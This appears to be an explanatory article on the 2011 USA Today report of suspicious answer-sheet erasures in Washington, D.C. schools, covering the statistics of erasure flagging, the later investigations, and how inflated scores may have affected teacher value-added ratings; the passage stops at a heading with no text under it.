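# The 2011 USA Today Report on Test Erasures in Washington, D.C., Schools

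## Test-score incentives in Washington schools and the erasures USA Today reported

In late March 2011, USA Today reported that answer sheets from many public schools in Washington, D.C., had improbably high numbers of wrong-to-right erasures, in which someone had erased a wrong answer and marked the right one. Jack Gillum and Marisol Bello wrote the story, *When standardized test scores soared in D.C., were the gains real?* (2011), which the Hechinger Report, an education news site, reprinted in full. Their records covered the 2008, 2009 and 2010 tests. In those years high scores earned school staff cash bonuses, and by 2010 teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. Gillum and Bello showed that the city's testing company had flagged classrooms in dozens of schools as statistically abnormal three years in a row, but they did not show that any particular person had cheated.

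### What the scores were worth, and from when

The test was the District of Columbia Comprehensive Assessment System (DC CAS), which students in grades three to eight and ten took each spring. Under the federal No Child Left Behind law, a school's standing depended on the share of its students who scored "proficient" or better. Schools that kept missing their targets could lose their whole teaching staff, be handed to an outside operator or close. Because proficiency is a cut-off, a few extra right answers from students just below it can raise a school's rate considerably. A separate practice test, the DC BAS, was given four times a year and did not affect federal funding, according to the *Closing Memorandum for File 11-000491* (Anderson, 2013), from a federal inquiry into the affair.

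Principals faced local pressure to raise test scores in addition to pressure from the federal law. In 2007 Mayor Adrian Fenty took control of the schools, and a largely advisory state board replaced the old school board. In the middle of that year, Fenty appointed Michelle Rhee chancellor of the District of Columbia Public Schools (DCPS). Aona Jefferson, a former principal who led the principals' association, told USA Today that Rhee met each principal every year and asked what gain to expect. Principals had told Jefferson that the expected answer was ten percentile points or more. Rhee appointed 91 principals in three years, and 39 of them no longer held those posts by August 2010. Some had left by choice, and others had one-year contracts that Rhee did not renew.

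The bonuses were called TEAM awards, for "Together Everyone Achieves More". In an interview that Anderson includes, an unnamed DCPS official told investigators that five-year federal grants, starting in the 2006-07 school year, funded the awards and that a school needed a gain of at least 20 percent to qualify. Principals received $10,000, teachers $8,000, educational assistants $4,000 to $6,000 and custodians $2,000. The official thought the money made people work harder but admitted it could also lead some to cheat.

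Noyes Education Campus, the school at the center of the USA Today story, won the awards twice. Gillum and Bello date the payments to 2008 and 2010. A Noyes employee told investigators that the awards were for the 2006-07 and 2008-09 school years, and that staff learned of the first one at a Christmas program. The DCPS official likewise said that staff learned of the new awards in 2007-08. If so, the April 2008 DC CAS was the first that teachers gave knowing how much a large gain would pay.

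IMPACT, the system that rates DCPS staff and ties pay and dismissal to the rating, began in the 2009-10 school year, so the spring 2010 test was the first that could count toward it. Ratings ran from "ineffective" to "highly effective". One former teacher at Davis Elementary told investigators that DCPS had dismissed him over a low rating, apparently because of his students' DC CAS scores, although his classroom observations had gone well. IMPACT began too late to have prompted any erasures on the 2008 or 2009 tests, but the bonuses, the federal sanctions and the principals' insecure contracts could have prompted them.

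### How a scanner finds an erasure

CTB/McGraw-Hill, the company that wrote and scored the DC CAS, used optical scanners that rated the darkness of every pencil mark from 0 to 15. A company employee told Anderson's investigators that the scanner treated marks at level 5 or above as intended answers, treated level 4 as an erasure, and ignored levels 1 to 3 as noise. Software then compared the erased mark and the final answer with the answer key and classified each change as wrong to right, right to wrong or wrong to wrong.

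The method can miss a very thorough erasure, which leaves a smudge below level 4, and can count a faint stray mark at level 4 as an erasure. In Georgia, where the same company screened the 2009 state tests, its staff checked 19,487 answer sheets by eye and confirmed more than 96% of the changes, according to the Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *GOSA CRCT Analysis Report* (2010). False counts at that rate are far too few to produce the D.C. numbers.

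Most erasures change a wrong answer to a right one, because students who change an answer usually have a reason. The State of New Jersey's *Erasure Analysis* counted about 1.2 million erasures on the state's tests for grades five to eight, and 58% of them replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The Washington classrooms stood out for their number of wrong-to-right erasures.

### Four standard deviations, or "one in 30,000"

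CTB/McGraw-Hill flagged a classroom when its average number of wrong-to-right erasures per student was four standard deviations above the average for all D.C. students in that grade on that test. (A standard deviation measures how far values typically fall from their average.) Gillum and Bello put the odds of this happening by chance at roughly one in 30,000. The figure comes from the normal, or bell-shaped, curve, in which about one value in 31,600 is more than four standard deviations above the average.

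The threshold for flagging a class depends on whether the standard deviation is that of individual students or of class averages. Class averages vary much less in erasures than individual students do, because heavy and light erasers cancel out. If μ is the average for all students, σ the standard deviation among individual students and n the class size, the average of a randomly drawn class has a standard deviation of σ/√n. In Georgia, the company flagged classes above μ + 3σ/√n. The same formula with Washington's stricter multiplier gives μ + 4σ/√n.

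The company probably adjusted for class size in Washington too, as that formula does, because it flagged a fifth-grade class at Bowen Elementary that would otherwise have passed. Turque (2009) reported in *Erasures on D.C. Tests Apparently Concentrated in Six Schools* that the class's 22 students averaged just over 11 wrong-to-right erasures in math in 2008, against a city average slightly below two. Their teacher said she had given no improper help and could not explain the number. Georgia's fifth-graders had almost the same average in math, 1.82, with a standard deviation of 2.54, so their figures can stand in for Washington's. The limit for a class of 22 is then 1.82 + 4 × 2.54/√22, or about 4 erasures per student, and the Bowen class is some 17 standard deviations above the mean for classes of that size. Without the division by √22, the limit would have been about 12.

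The one-in-30,000 figure also assumes that erasure counts are normally distributed, which is not quite true. On Georgia's seventh-grade reading test, at least half the students made no wrong-to-right erasures, 95% made three or fewer, and one made 33. Given those figures, the limit for a class of 20 is just under 2 per student, and one child with 33 would push an otherwise average class over it. The company itself cautioned in Georgia that the normal curve is only approximate for small classes.

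A bigger weakness is the assumption that students erase independently. Children in one room share a teacher, a set of instructions and often a level of ability. If their erasure counts had even a modest correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average for a class of 22 would be 1.76 times what the formula gives, and the one-in-30,000 event would become roughly a one-in-90 event. The Bowen class would still be more than nine standard deviations above the mean. The assumptions therefore matter a lot for classrooms just over the limit but hardly affect the results for the extreme ones.

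Chance alone does not plausibly explain the total. The Washington Post's *Suspicious DC CAS erasures down in 2011, but OSSE withholds school-by-school data* (2011) reports 253 flagged classrooms for 2009 and 128 for 2011, the latter less than 3% of all classrooms. That implies a little over 4,200 classrooms. Under the company's model, about one of them would be falsely flagged every seven years. Something, not necessarily cheating, made students' erasures in the flagged classrooms resemble one another.

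The scanners also could not show who made an erasure. The mark looks the same whether a student reconsidered an answer, a student acted on a teacher's hint, or an adult changed the answer alone after school. The scanning company's machines could not identify the type of pencil lead or match it across sheets. Schools kept the completed sheets until a shipping company collected them, so staff had at least some opportunity to alter them. In a March 2009 report to D.C. officials, the scanning company warned against drawing conclusions about cheating from the data alone, but said the data could properly be used to identify cases for follow-up.

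### Noyes Education Campus

The share of Noyes students proficient in math rose from 10% in 2006 to 58% in 2008. In reading, it was 24% in 2006, 44% in 2007, 62% in 2008, 84% in 2009 and 61% in 2010. The U.S. Department of Education named Noyes a National Blue Ribbon School in 2009, and DCPS made its principal, Wayne Ryan, the focus of recruitment advertisements.

The testing company flagged six of the eight Noyes classrooms that took the tests in 2008, and 80% of the school's classrooms in both 2009 and 2010, Gillum and Bello found. In one seventh-grade classroom, students averaged 12.7 wrong-to-right erasures on the 2009 reading test, while the average for all D.C. seventh-graders was below 1. Statisticians whom the reporters consulted said that winning a Powerball jackpot was more likely than getting such an average by chance. The average was also high compared with Georgia's figures,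 a comparison that doesn't assume a normal distribution. In Georgia, 95% of individual seventh-graders made three or fewer such erasures in reading, and the Noyes class averaged about four times that number.

The score history is harder to interpret than the erasures. Fourth-grade math proficiency jumped from 22% in 2007 to 84% in 2008 and stood at 52% in 2010, but each year's scores came from different children, and a grade at the school may have had only one or two classes. Similar swings occurred elsewhere. *USA Today: Some Test Gains May Be Hard to Believe* (Robelen, 2011) notes that the newspaper's wider series on six states and D.C. found 1,610 suspiciously large one-year gains and 317 equally large declines.

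Reading proficiency at Noyes rose 20 points between the 2006 and 2007 tests, before Rhee took office and apparently before staff knew of the new bonuses. That rise is hard to explain in any account that begins with Rhee. The company began flagging erasures with the 2008 tests, so there is no comparable count for earlier years. One parent, Marvin Tucker, had doubted the scores as early as 2003, when his daughter was rated proficient in math while still struggling to add and subtract.

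In 2010, reading proficiency at Noyes fell 23 points, compared with an average drop of 4 points across D.C. elementary schools, while the share of flagged classrooms stayed at 80%. If erasures were holding the scores up, one would expect erasures to have fallen too. They may have, because a classroom was flagged whenever it exceeded the limit, no matter by how much. The number of erasures per student could have dropped sharply while every flagged classroom stayed above the limit.

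Two former Noyes teachers told Gillum and Bello that scores did not match what they saw in class. One, who spoke anonymously, said that students could not have made the corrections themselves because they did not check their work. But another teacher told investigators that the high scores came from extra tutoring and hard work, and blamed the later fall on a change of curriculum. Ryan declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

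### How many schools

The most widely repeated figure was Gillum and Bello's count of 103 schools, more than half the city's total, that had erasure rates above the D.C. average at least once since 2008. Taken literally, this figure means very little, because a school with an even chance of being above average each year has a seven-in-eight chance of being above average at least once in three years. A reader made the same argument with coin tosses in a comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's post *Wobegon on the Potomac* (2011), and the reply there was that the figure was "unexceptional".

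The number 103 may be correct but poorly described. A USA Today follow-up, which The Hechinger Report also carried, described more than half of D.C. schools as "cited" for unusually high erasure rates, which suggests that they had been flagged. The total is plausible, since 96 schools were flagged in 2008 and only seven others would need to have been flagged in the next two years to reach 103. If the figure does count flagged schools, it is meaningful, but it depends almost entirely on the 2008 list, which is the most disputed of the three.

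The yearly counts of flagged schools were 96, then 46, then 41. For 2008, however, Turque reported 45 schools from the analysis that officials released in September 2009, and HuffPost (2013) described a memo in which a consultant put the number at 70.

| DC CAS | Schools flagged | Reported by | Schools covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 96 | Gillum and Bello | Not stated; may include charters |
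| 2008 | 70 | HuffPost | Not stated |
| 2008 | 45 | Turque | The city's 150 public schools |
| 2009 | 46 | Gillum and Bello | D.C. public schools |
| 2010 | 41 | Gillum and Bello | DCPS schools |

The Office of the State Superintendent of Education (OSSE), which oversees testing in the District, had sent DCPS two lists for 2008, compiled by two statistical methods. *26-School D.C. Cheating Probe 'Inconclusive'* (Turque, 2009) reports that Deputy Mayor Victor Reinoso said a second firm's study had produced very different numbers of schools and classrooms. The correspondence HuffPost reviewed includes an argument over a more conservative method that would flag fewer schools. In the same correspondence, CTB/McGraw-Hill complained that the statistic calculated for each school and classroom matched no known approach to erasure analysis.

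Gillum and Bello do not say which method produced the count of 96. If it was the looser one, and the later counts came from the stricter one, then the drop from 96 to 46 mostly reflects the change in method, and the comparable counts, 45, 46 and 41, are nearly flat. The set of schools may also have changed, since the 2008 analysis included charter schools, which DCPS does not run. The fall after 2008 therefore may not reflect less cheating, and it does not prove that tighter security worked.

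The threshold was a policy choice. By the 2014 tests, OSSE was telling the testing company how many standard deviations to use. OSSE investigated only when a group of students had two or more different flags or had high erasures in the same subject in consecutive years.

Eight of the ten schools that won TEAM awards for their 2007 and 2008 gains were among the 96 flagged, only slightly more than the six or seven expected by chance if the list covered 96 of about 150 schools. The share of classrooms flagged within schools is more informative. At Hearst, Winston and Aiton, all award winners, the company flagged at least 85% of classrooms.

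### Innocent explanations, and Haladyna's reply

Students can lose their place on the answer sheet, fill in a run of wrong rows and then correct them all. They also change more answers when teachers urge them to review their work. DC Public Schools added in *DCPS Underscores Its Commitment to Testing Integrity* that the DC CAS had no time limit. It also said that one teacher had told students to cross out wrong choices with an "X", which some might have done on the answer sheet instead of in the booklet. The principal of Langdon, another school with several flagged classrooms, recalled erasers that left greasy red marks.

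Some of these explanations are better than others. The missing time limit applied to every classroom in the city, so it cannot explain why some classrooms differed so much from the average. A few students losing their place could get a class near the limit flagged, but could not produce an average of 12.7. Careful reviewing and bad erasers should raise every kind of erasure. At New Jersey's proportions, a class with 12.7 wrong-to-right changes per student would also show about nine of the other kinds. The company's software sorted all three kinds, so someone could have checked this, but Gillum and Bello give only the wrong-to-right figure for the Noyes class. The "X" explanation is the strongest, because crossing out and then erasing wrong choices would register as wrong-to-right on every question the student got right. It would also leave several smudges on a single question, which an inspection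 of the sheets would reveal.

Thomas Haladyna, a testing specialist and professor emeritus at Arizona State University, responded to the innocent explanations for the erasures. He told Gillum and Bello that when whole classrooms have both very rare erasure counts and fast-rising scores, someone may have tampered with the answer sheets, perhaps after collection, though he did not call this proof.

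The combination of erasures and gains is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because every wrong-to-right change adds a point whoever makes it, so honest corrections would also link the two. The two also did not always occur together. Of the six schools where Turque found the flags most concentrated in 2008, five gained more than the city average, but Langdon's scores barely moved. Still, the evidence was ample for the investigation Haladyna was arguing for. All the experts the newspaper consulted agreed that such numbers should lead to inquiries at the schools themselves, but DCPS carried out none after the 2008 tests.

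## The warnings and investigations, 2008 to 2013

More than two years before USA Today's story, OSSE asked DCPS to investigate the erasures on the 2008 test, and DCPS let the request lapse. Outside firms and two inspectors general carried out six reviews over the following years, but nobody appears to have gone back to the 2008 answer sheets.

| Review | Who ordered it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
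| Caveon, first | DCPS | 2009 test |
| Caveon, second | DCPS | 2010 test |
| D.C. inspector general | Requested by the chancellor | Noyes, chiefly the 2010 test |
| Federal inspector general | Began as help for the D.C. inquiry, then took up a whistleblower suit | Whether false scores had won federal money |
| Alvarez & Marsal, two reviews | OSSE | 2011 and 2012 tests |

### The request that lapsed

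In 2008, the testing company told Deborah Gist, the state superintendent who headed OSSE, about the erasures (Breslow, 2013, *Education Department Finds No Evidence Of Widespread Cheating On D.C. Exams*). Anderson includes a fuller account that a former OSSE official gave federal agents. According to that account, OSSE raised the erasures with the chancellor's office in October and then tried again, but got no reply either time. It then sent a letter dated November 21. The chancellor's office responded by questioning the statistics and asking for a different method, and in January 2009 it asked for more time, which OSSE granted. The official thought DCPS was "stalling".

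DCPS staff gave investigators other reasons. An official in the chancellor's office said that DCPS never settled the matter because OSSE's two lists of schools differed, and that DCPS had no method for such an investigation. The lists did differ, but a dispute over how many schools belonged on them was a poor reason to visit none. Another former official thought the inquiry ended because the 2009 tests were too close, though those tests were over by May.

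### The Sanford memo

In late January 2009, DCPS showed OSSE's letter to a consultant, Fay "Sandy" Sanford, who wrote a four-page confidential memo within days. Maxwell's *Secret Memo Suggests Cheating Likely Widespread in D.C. Under Rhee* (2013) reports that Sanford urged Rhee and her senior staff to take seriously the possibility that nearly 200 teachers at 70 schools had changed students' answers. Sanford singled out Aiton, one of the schools that had won bonuses. He also wanted very few people to know about the study (*usa today picks up rhee cheating memo*, 2013).

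The memo is better evidence of what DCPS could have known than of what happened in classrooms. A consultant, evidently Sanford (the government blacked out the name), told investigators that DCPS had hired him to give an opinion, not to investigate. He worked from OSSE's letter and erasure data, so the figure of nearly 200 seems to count teachers based only on high erasures in their classes.

John Merrow, a television journalist who had covered Rhee for years, published the memo in April 2013. He wrote that Rhee had "glossed over what appeared to be widespread cheating" (quoted in Daily Kos' *Michelle Rhee was warned about scope of DC test cheating*, 2013). Rhee replied that she did not remember the memo and cited the two inspectors general. She later told the Los Angeles Times that she "didn't see the memo" and that Sanford was describing "something that we already broadly knew" (quoted in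 Ravitch, 2013). Her later answer matters more than who read the memo, because in it she concedes that the leadership already knew of the problem in outline.

*Michelle Rhee probably blew it on cheating—but got much else right* (2013), a commentary from the same week, took a milder view. It found poor judgment, but no reason to believe that Rhee or her successor, Kaya Henderson, had encouraged cheating or covered up illegal behavior.

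Investigators had the memo before it became public. Federal agents obtained the consultant's documents by subpoena in September 2011, and D.C. agents had a copy by July 2012, before either office announced its findings.

### Caveon's two reviews

After the 2009 results, DCPS hired Caveon, a test-security company, to review erasure rates and security procedures. The official in the chancellor's office told investigators that the review cost $100,000 and that Caveon delivered its final report in February 2010. Caveon found no definitive evidence of cheating and recommended stricter procedures. DCPS barred some staff from testing but fired nobody.

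Caveon's staff interviewed teachers. D.C. investigators had heard that central-office employees were present at some of these interviews. The official said she had not heard this before. If this was true, some teachers had to discuss possible misconduct in front of their employer.

One case from this review shows how hard the evidence was to classify. A teacher at Burrville Elementary told Caveon she thought teachers were responsible for cleaning up stray marks on answer sheets. The official said Caveon cleared her, though OSSE had apparently thrown out her class's 2009 scores. If a student had marked two answers and a teacher erased the wrong one, the scanner would have recorded a wrong-to-right erasure, whatever the teacher intended.

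The second review covered the 2010 test and produced the only confirmed case of cheating at Noyes. Caveon was interviewing staff at the school by about December 2010, three months before USA Today's story. In May 2011 the company confirmed the cheating and reported "possible irregularities" at C.W. Harris and Leckie elementary schools, according to the Washington Examiner's *Inspector general confirms cheating at D.C. elementary school*. DCPS dismissed a Noyes teacher that month.

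That teacher told federal agents that, for the April 2010 DC CAS, the school's test coordinator had instructed teachers to seat students by their expected results, with those just short of proficiency at the back, far from the window in the door. He said he looked over those students' shoulders during the test and pointed at wrong answers until they changed them. He also said he had received a copy of the test the week before and used it to write practice questions. The coordinator denied handing out tests early or arranging seats to help anyone cheat.

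With the teacher's method, students would have made the wrong-to-right erasures themselves, so a classroom could be flagged without anyone altering the answer sheets after school. But he was describing the 2010 test, on which reading scores at Noyes fell, so his conduct that year cannot explain the earlier rise in the school's scores.

### The D.C. inspector general

Henderson asked the D.C. inspector general, Charles Willoughby, to investigate on March 29, 2011, a day or so after the newspaper story. According to HuffPost, his office took 17 months to produce a 14-page report on one school. The office did not examine the erasures from the 2007-08 school year.

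In *Testimony of Charles J. Willoughby, Inspector General*, Willoughby (2013) described weak security at Noyes over at least three school years. Test booklets arrived early and sat in a locked office to which at least three people had keys. Answer sheets stayed in that office overnight, and students got the same sheets back each day with their earlier answers on them. Willoughby found that one teacher had apparently helped students spot wrong answers, and he had anecdotal evidence that staff received booklets early. He found nothing to corroborate the allegation that Noyes staff had changed answers on the sheets.

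Witnesses disagreed about how well outside monitors could observe the testing. Two DCPS monitors said the test coordinator had told them not to enter classrooms with closed doors, and both thought most of the rooms they saw had no second adult. The coordinator and the principal denied both points. Two OSSE monitors said nobody had told them to stay out, but one recalled that the door of the room where the tests were kept seemed to be propped open throughout his visit.

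Willoughby's reasons for not investigating schools beyond Noyes are open to serious objections. He said that unusual erasures alone were not enough to conclude that someone had cheated. That is true, but deciding whether to investigate requires much less evidence. He also said Caveon's report offered no leads, which made his inquiry depend on an earlier one whose thoroughness critics already doubted. Several of the people interviewed had worked at other schools, and none reported cheating there. But nearly all the Noyes employees interviewed said they knew of no cheating at Noyes either, apart from rumors about the dismissed teacher.

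Willoughby also argued that the Noyes inquiry had revealed no signs of widespread cheating, but an inquiry into one school could hardly have shown what happened in dozens of others. His other argument was that cheating would have diminished once people knew of an investigation, but one requested in 2011 could not have deterred anyone in 2008. He accepted that many of the security problems might exist elsewhere. He recommended that schools receive booklets on the day of the test, give students a blank answer sheet each day, and put at least two adults besides the teacher in every room.

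### The federal file and the Cothorne suit

The federal Education Department's inspector general agreed in April 2011 to help with the D.C. inquiry. On May 3 Adell Cothorne, then principal of Noyes, sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over money obtained by fraud. Cothorne alleged that DCPS had used inflated DC CAS scores to win federal awards, including about $75 million from the Race to the Top program.

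However, the incident Cothorne described involved the DC BAS, the practice test. She told the PBS program Frontline that she had found three employees in an office with completed practice-test sheets and erasers, and that one joked about having to erase a spider a child had drawn. She said scores fell by 25 percent after she tightened security. Henderson responded that DCPS had no record of Cothorne reporting any tampering, and that Cothorne had not mentioned it to independent investigators. Cothorne's lawyers said they had documents showing that she did report it, and that the investigators had questioned her before the incidents happened.

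Two Noyes teachers gave accounts that fit hers. Both had asked students to mark their DC BAS answers in the test booklet as well as on the answer sheet, and both kept the booklets. One noticed scores that looked too high, compared the two records for two or three students, and found more correct answers on the sheets than in the booklets. She said a colleague had seen the same thing in his class. The other, the teacher DCPS later dismissed, checked three or four students after a test in about November 2010 and found five to twelve extra correct answers on their sheets. A third teacher who kept booklets said she had never noticed a discrepancy.

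These accounts are the most direct evidence that someone altered students' answers at Noyes. They involve few students, and children can make mistakes when copying answers from a booklet to a sheet, but such mistakes should lower scores more often than raise them. The accounts also concern a test that brought no federal money, so they did little to support Cothorne's case. It is also unclear whether Willoughby's office knew of them. Federal agents conducted both interviews while the suit was under seal, and until May 2012 they could not tell their D.C. colleagues what they had learned through the suit.

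Evidence from other schools mostly concerned the DC CAS. A former Hearst Elementary official, apparently its principal, told agents that 88% of the previous year's third-graders had been proficient in reading and 92% in math, on a test taken before he arrived. He did not believe the students were working at that level. On the next test, neither figure exceeded 70%. When someone at a principals' meeting asked about the drop, he said he thought the earlier scores were wrong, and she in effect agreed. His judgment deserves some weight, but the drop is only weak evidence for it, because the class had only about 26 children. In groups that small, chance differences between one year's children and the next have a standard deviation of about 11 points.

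At C.W. Harris, new teachers complained that students did worse on the DC BAS than their earlier DC CAS scores implied. A teacher at Davis Elementary said that two students rated proficient in reading on the DC CAS were reading at a first-grade level. Neither school's witness could offer proof of cheating.

At J.O. Wilson Elementary, however, where 80% of classrooms had been flagged in 2009, a staff member asked a proctor to watch how much students in one class erased during the 2010 or 2011 test. The proctor reported that they erased "unmercifully", or a word to that effect. The school's check was informal, but it is a rare case of somebody watching students erase.

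The closing memorandum, dated January 17, 2013, drew on interviews with 48 people, most of them connected with Noyes. The two offices had shared many of these interviews, so their conclusions were not independent. Federal investigators confirmed one instance of cheating on the DC CAS, the one Willoughby had reported, and found no evidence that D.C. officials had knowingly made false claims. They thought D.C. would probably have received the money regardless of its scores, but said they could not determine the true scores. The Justice Department had declined to join the suit in September 2012.

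### Alvarez & Marsal

For the 2011 test, OSSE's reviewers selected classrooms that met two of three criteria: unusual erasures, unusual gains, or an odd spread of scores within the class. HuffPost reports that the criteria flagged 38 schools, 23 of which had some kind of violation. Three schools (Martin Luther King, Langdon and Perry Street Prep) had violations rated "critical", and OSSE threw out the affected results. Langdon had also been among the schools with the most concentrated flags in 2008.

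The next review, apparently of the 2012 test, covered charter schools as well as DCPS. According to the DC Public Charter School Board's *dc cas test integrity investigation identifies critical irregularities four charter schools* (2014), reviewers visited schools, interviewed staff, and found critical irregularities, a category for tampering or academic fraud, at four charter schools.

### "No widespread cheating", or never properly investigated

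Henderson said in August 2012 that the inspector general's report should "put to rest claims about widespread wrong-doing", according to DC Public Schools' *Chancellor Henderson Releases Inspector General's Report on Testing Integrity in 2010* (2012). Rhee said the federal findings confirmed that the vast majority of educators would never cheat. Their case was reasonable, since several organizations had looked, one of them with subpoena power, and none had found cheating on a large scale. The official in the chancellor's office added that D.C. schools had a culture of "tattle-tales", yet nobody had called to report cheating. The best evidence for their view is the 2011 review, because reviewers followed up a list of flagged schools and rated only three cases critical. But students took that test in April 2011, days after the story broke, which gave anyone inclined to cheat a good reason not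 to.

Merrow and other critics thought nobody had seriously tried to find out whether cheating was widespread. Jay Mathews, a Washington Post columnist, wrote of "three inadequate investigations financed with D.C. tax dollars". Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, objected that Willoughby had studied one school when more than half had suspicious results. Their case is strongest for 2008, the year with the most flagged schools. DCPS dropped its inquiry into that year's test, Caveon started with the next one, and Willoughby did not include the 2008 erasures. A DCPS employee told investigators that the district had no written records of testing incidents from that spring because monitors had no form for reporting them. The failure to find widespread cheating is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen in 2008, though it is not evidence that it did.

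Weingarten cited Atlanta as the model of a full investigation. Caveon had recommended a broader set of services there than in Washington, which the official in the chancellor's office took as a sign that Atlanta's problems were worse. Atlanta may have had more cheating, but its investigators also had more ways to find it, including many anonymous complaints. Prosecutors there eventually indicted 35 educators. In Washington, federal prosecutors learned of Cothorne's suit in July 2011 and chose not to assign a criminal attorney.

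### The argument from falling scores

Critics also pointed to later drops in scores. Ravitch (2013), in *test scores at dc school at epicenter of cheating scandal*, observed that scores at Noyes had soared and then plummeted, and that this had apparently happened at other schools too. Scores would fall if adults had been changing answers and tighter security stopped them.

Scores could also fall for other reasons. Flagged schools are likely to have had unusually high scores, which tend to drift back toward the average. The students tested also change each year. Noyes employees blamed the 2010 drop on transfers from closing schools and a jump in special-education students, although their estimates of that jump varied widely. Even a drop caused by tighter security does not necessarily mean that adults had cheated. OSSE increased the number of test versions from two to four (in 2011, according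 to one official), which made it harder for students to copy from a neighbor.

At J.O. Wilson, proficiency fell from 77% to 53% in reading and from 68% to 53% in math between 2010 and 2011. If the school tested three classes of about 25, chance differences between two separate groups of children would have a standard deviation of around 8 points. The math drop is about twice that and the reading drop three times, so chance is a poor explanation for the reading scores. The school said that most of its students came from outside its boundaries and that nearly all new transfers arrived far below grade level. Those transfers could account for the drop if enough of them arrived in a single year.

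A fairer test would compare flagged schools with unflagged ones that had equally high scores and similar student turnover in 2010. If scores fell much further at the flagged schools in 2011, normal year-to-year variation and new students would not be enough to explain the larger drop.

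## The firing of Sarah Wysocki and the dispute over value-added scores

Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher at MacFarland Middle School, lost her job in July 2011 and thought the reason was that her students' 2010 test scores had been inflated. Higher scores in 2010 raised the standard that DCPS applied to those students' next teachers, so inflated scores would have lowered her rating. The published evidence doesn't settle whether she was right. Bill Turque reported the case in the Washington Post in March 2012, in *‘Creative ... motivating’ and fired*. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil used it as the opening example of *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), a book about harmful uses of statistical models.

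### Good reviews and a low score

Wysocki joined DCPS in 2009. In her first year, classroom observers gave her many twos on a four-point scale, her value-added score was low, and her overall rating was "minimally effective". In 2010-11, Turque found, observers gave her threes and fours instead. Her assistant principal urged her to share her methods with colleagues, and the head of the parents' association thought her one of the best teachers he had met. But on the spring 2011 test, her students averaged 54.2 out of 99 in reading, below the predicted 59, and 56.2 in math, more than 6 points below the prediction.

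For teachers who had a value-added score, it made up 50% of the IMPACT rating that year. Classroom observations made up 35%, commitment to the school community 10%, and the whole school's value-added score 5%. DCPS (2010) explained in its guidebook for teachers that it scored each part from 1 to 4, multiplied each score by its percentage, and added the results to get a total between 100 and 400. Teachers with fewer than 175 points were "ineffective" and faced dismissal. Those with at least 175 but fewer than 250 were "minimally effective" and faced dismissal if they got that rating two years in a row.

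Wysocki received 112 points for her observation score of 3.2. If she scored 3 on the two smaller parts, she received another 45 points and needed a value-added score of 1.86 to reach 250 and keep her job. With the lowest possible value-added score, 1, she would still have had 207 points, too many for an "ineffective" rating. Her value-added score therefore determined her 2011 rating, but DCPS could dismiss her only because her first-year rating had also been low.

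Wysocki was one of 206 teachers, about 5% of the teaching force, whom DCPS dismissed that summer over their ratings. Another 663 qualified for bonuses or raises (Sawchuk, 2011, *D.C. Evaluations Target Hundreds for Firing or Bonuses*). Most of the 206 probably had no value-added score, because only reading and math teachers in grades four to eight could get one, a group Turque put at about 12% of teachers. Of the teachers DCPS had dismissed in 2010, apparently only 26 had value-added scores (Education Week, 2010). O'Neil is therefore wrong to present all 206 as having received failing scores from the value-added model.

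### How the model worked

DCPS hired Mathematica Policy Research, a firm in Princeton, New Jersey, to calculate the scores. *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added in DC, 2011-2012 School Year* (Isenberg and Hock 2012) gives the fullest description of the method close to Wysocki's year, and reports that the method had not changed in substance since the year before. The model predicted what each student would have scored with an average D.C. teacher. A teacher's value-added was roughly the difference between their students' actual average score and the predicted average.

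The predictions came from a regression, a statistical method that estimates how several factors together relate to an outcome. Mathematica ran it separately for math and reading. In simplified notation, the equation for one student was:

Y = λP + ωQ + βX + τ + ε

Y is the student's score this year, P the previous year's score in the same subject, and Q the previous year's score in the other subject. X stands for eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, limited English, learning disabilities and the previous year's attendance. The coefficients λ, ω and β are the weights on these factors, τ is the teacher's effect, and ε is everything the model leaves out. Averaged across grades, λ was 0.712 in math and 0.601 in reading, so an extra point on the previous year's reading test raised a student's predicted reading score by about 0.6 points.

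Mathematica then corrected for luck on the earlier test. Students have good and bad days, so last year's scores predict this year's less well than true ability would. Without a correction, teachers whose students started low would get lower estimates partly because of that low start. Mathematica used the test publisher's figures on how consistent the scores were to estimate what λ and ω would be without this noise. It also rescaled the teachers' estimates to have the same average and spread in every grade.

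Mathematica then pulled each estimate toward the average, a step called shrinkage, and pulled uncertain estimates furthest. If s is the standard error of a teacher's estimate (its typical error) and σ is the standard deviation of true teacher effects, Mathematica multiplied the estimate by approximately σ²/(σ² + s²). If σ were 4 and s were 3, for example, an estimate of −6 would become about −3.8. Teachers with fewer than 15 students received no score. Finally, Mathematica used a method chosen by DCPS to convert the results to the scale from 1 to 4, with 3 for an average DCPS teacher.

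### What happens when last year's scores are too high

Suppose 14 of a teacher's 25 students arrive with scores inflated by 10 points, and λ is 0.7. The class's predicted average is too high by 14/25 × 10 × 0.7, or 3.9 points, and the teacher's estimate is too low by the same amount. The table repeats this calculation with the coefficients that Isenberg and Hock report, and compares the error with the spread of fifth-grade teachers' estimates and with Wysocki's own shortfall.

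| Points on the test | Math | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Error if only that subject's earlier scores were inflated | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Error if both subjects' earlier scores were inflated | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Standard deviation of fifth-grade teachers' estimates, 2011-12 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Wysocki's shortfall, 2010-11 | more than 6 | 4.8 |

A 3.4-point error is large enough to make an exactly average reading teacher appear worse than about 87% of colleagues, if teachers' estimates follow a normal curve.

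The correction for luck doesn't help, because it assumes that errors on the earlier test are random and cancel out, while tampering moves scores in one direction. It makes the problem slightly worse, since it raises λ and so passes more of the inflation on to the prediction. Shrinkage would remove part of the error. Because the model compares teachers with one another, inflation lowers a teacher's score only if the incoming students' scores were inflated more than those of other teachers' students.

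Mathematica could have avoided the problem by leaving out suspect scores, but its reports give no sign that it did. Isenberg and Hock list the reasons for excluding students, which don't include high erasures: conflicting enrollment records, a test from the wrong grade, a missing earlier score, or a skipped or repeated grade. Scores that OSSE had thrown out may have counted as missing, though Isenberg and Hock don't say so. *Measuring Teacher Value Added in DC, 2012-2013 School Year* (Isenberg and Walsh, 2014) also lists no exclusion rule about erasures.

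The issue was public before Wysocki's appeal. Loewus (2012) recalled in *When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense* that in July 2011 an Education Week blogger had pointed out that DCPS was calculating value-added from the scores of 100 schools still under investigation. The warning was sound, although the number probably comes from USA Today's disputed count of 103 schools.

### Did this happen to Wysocki?

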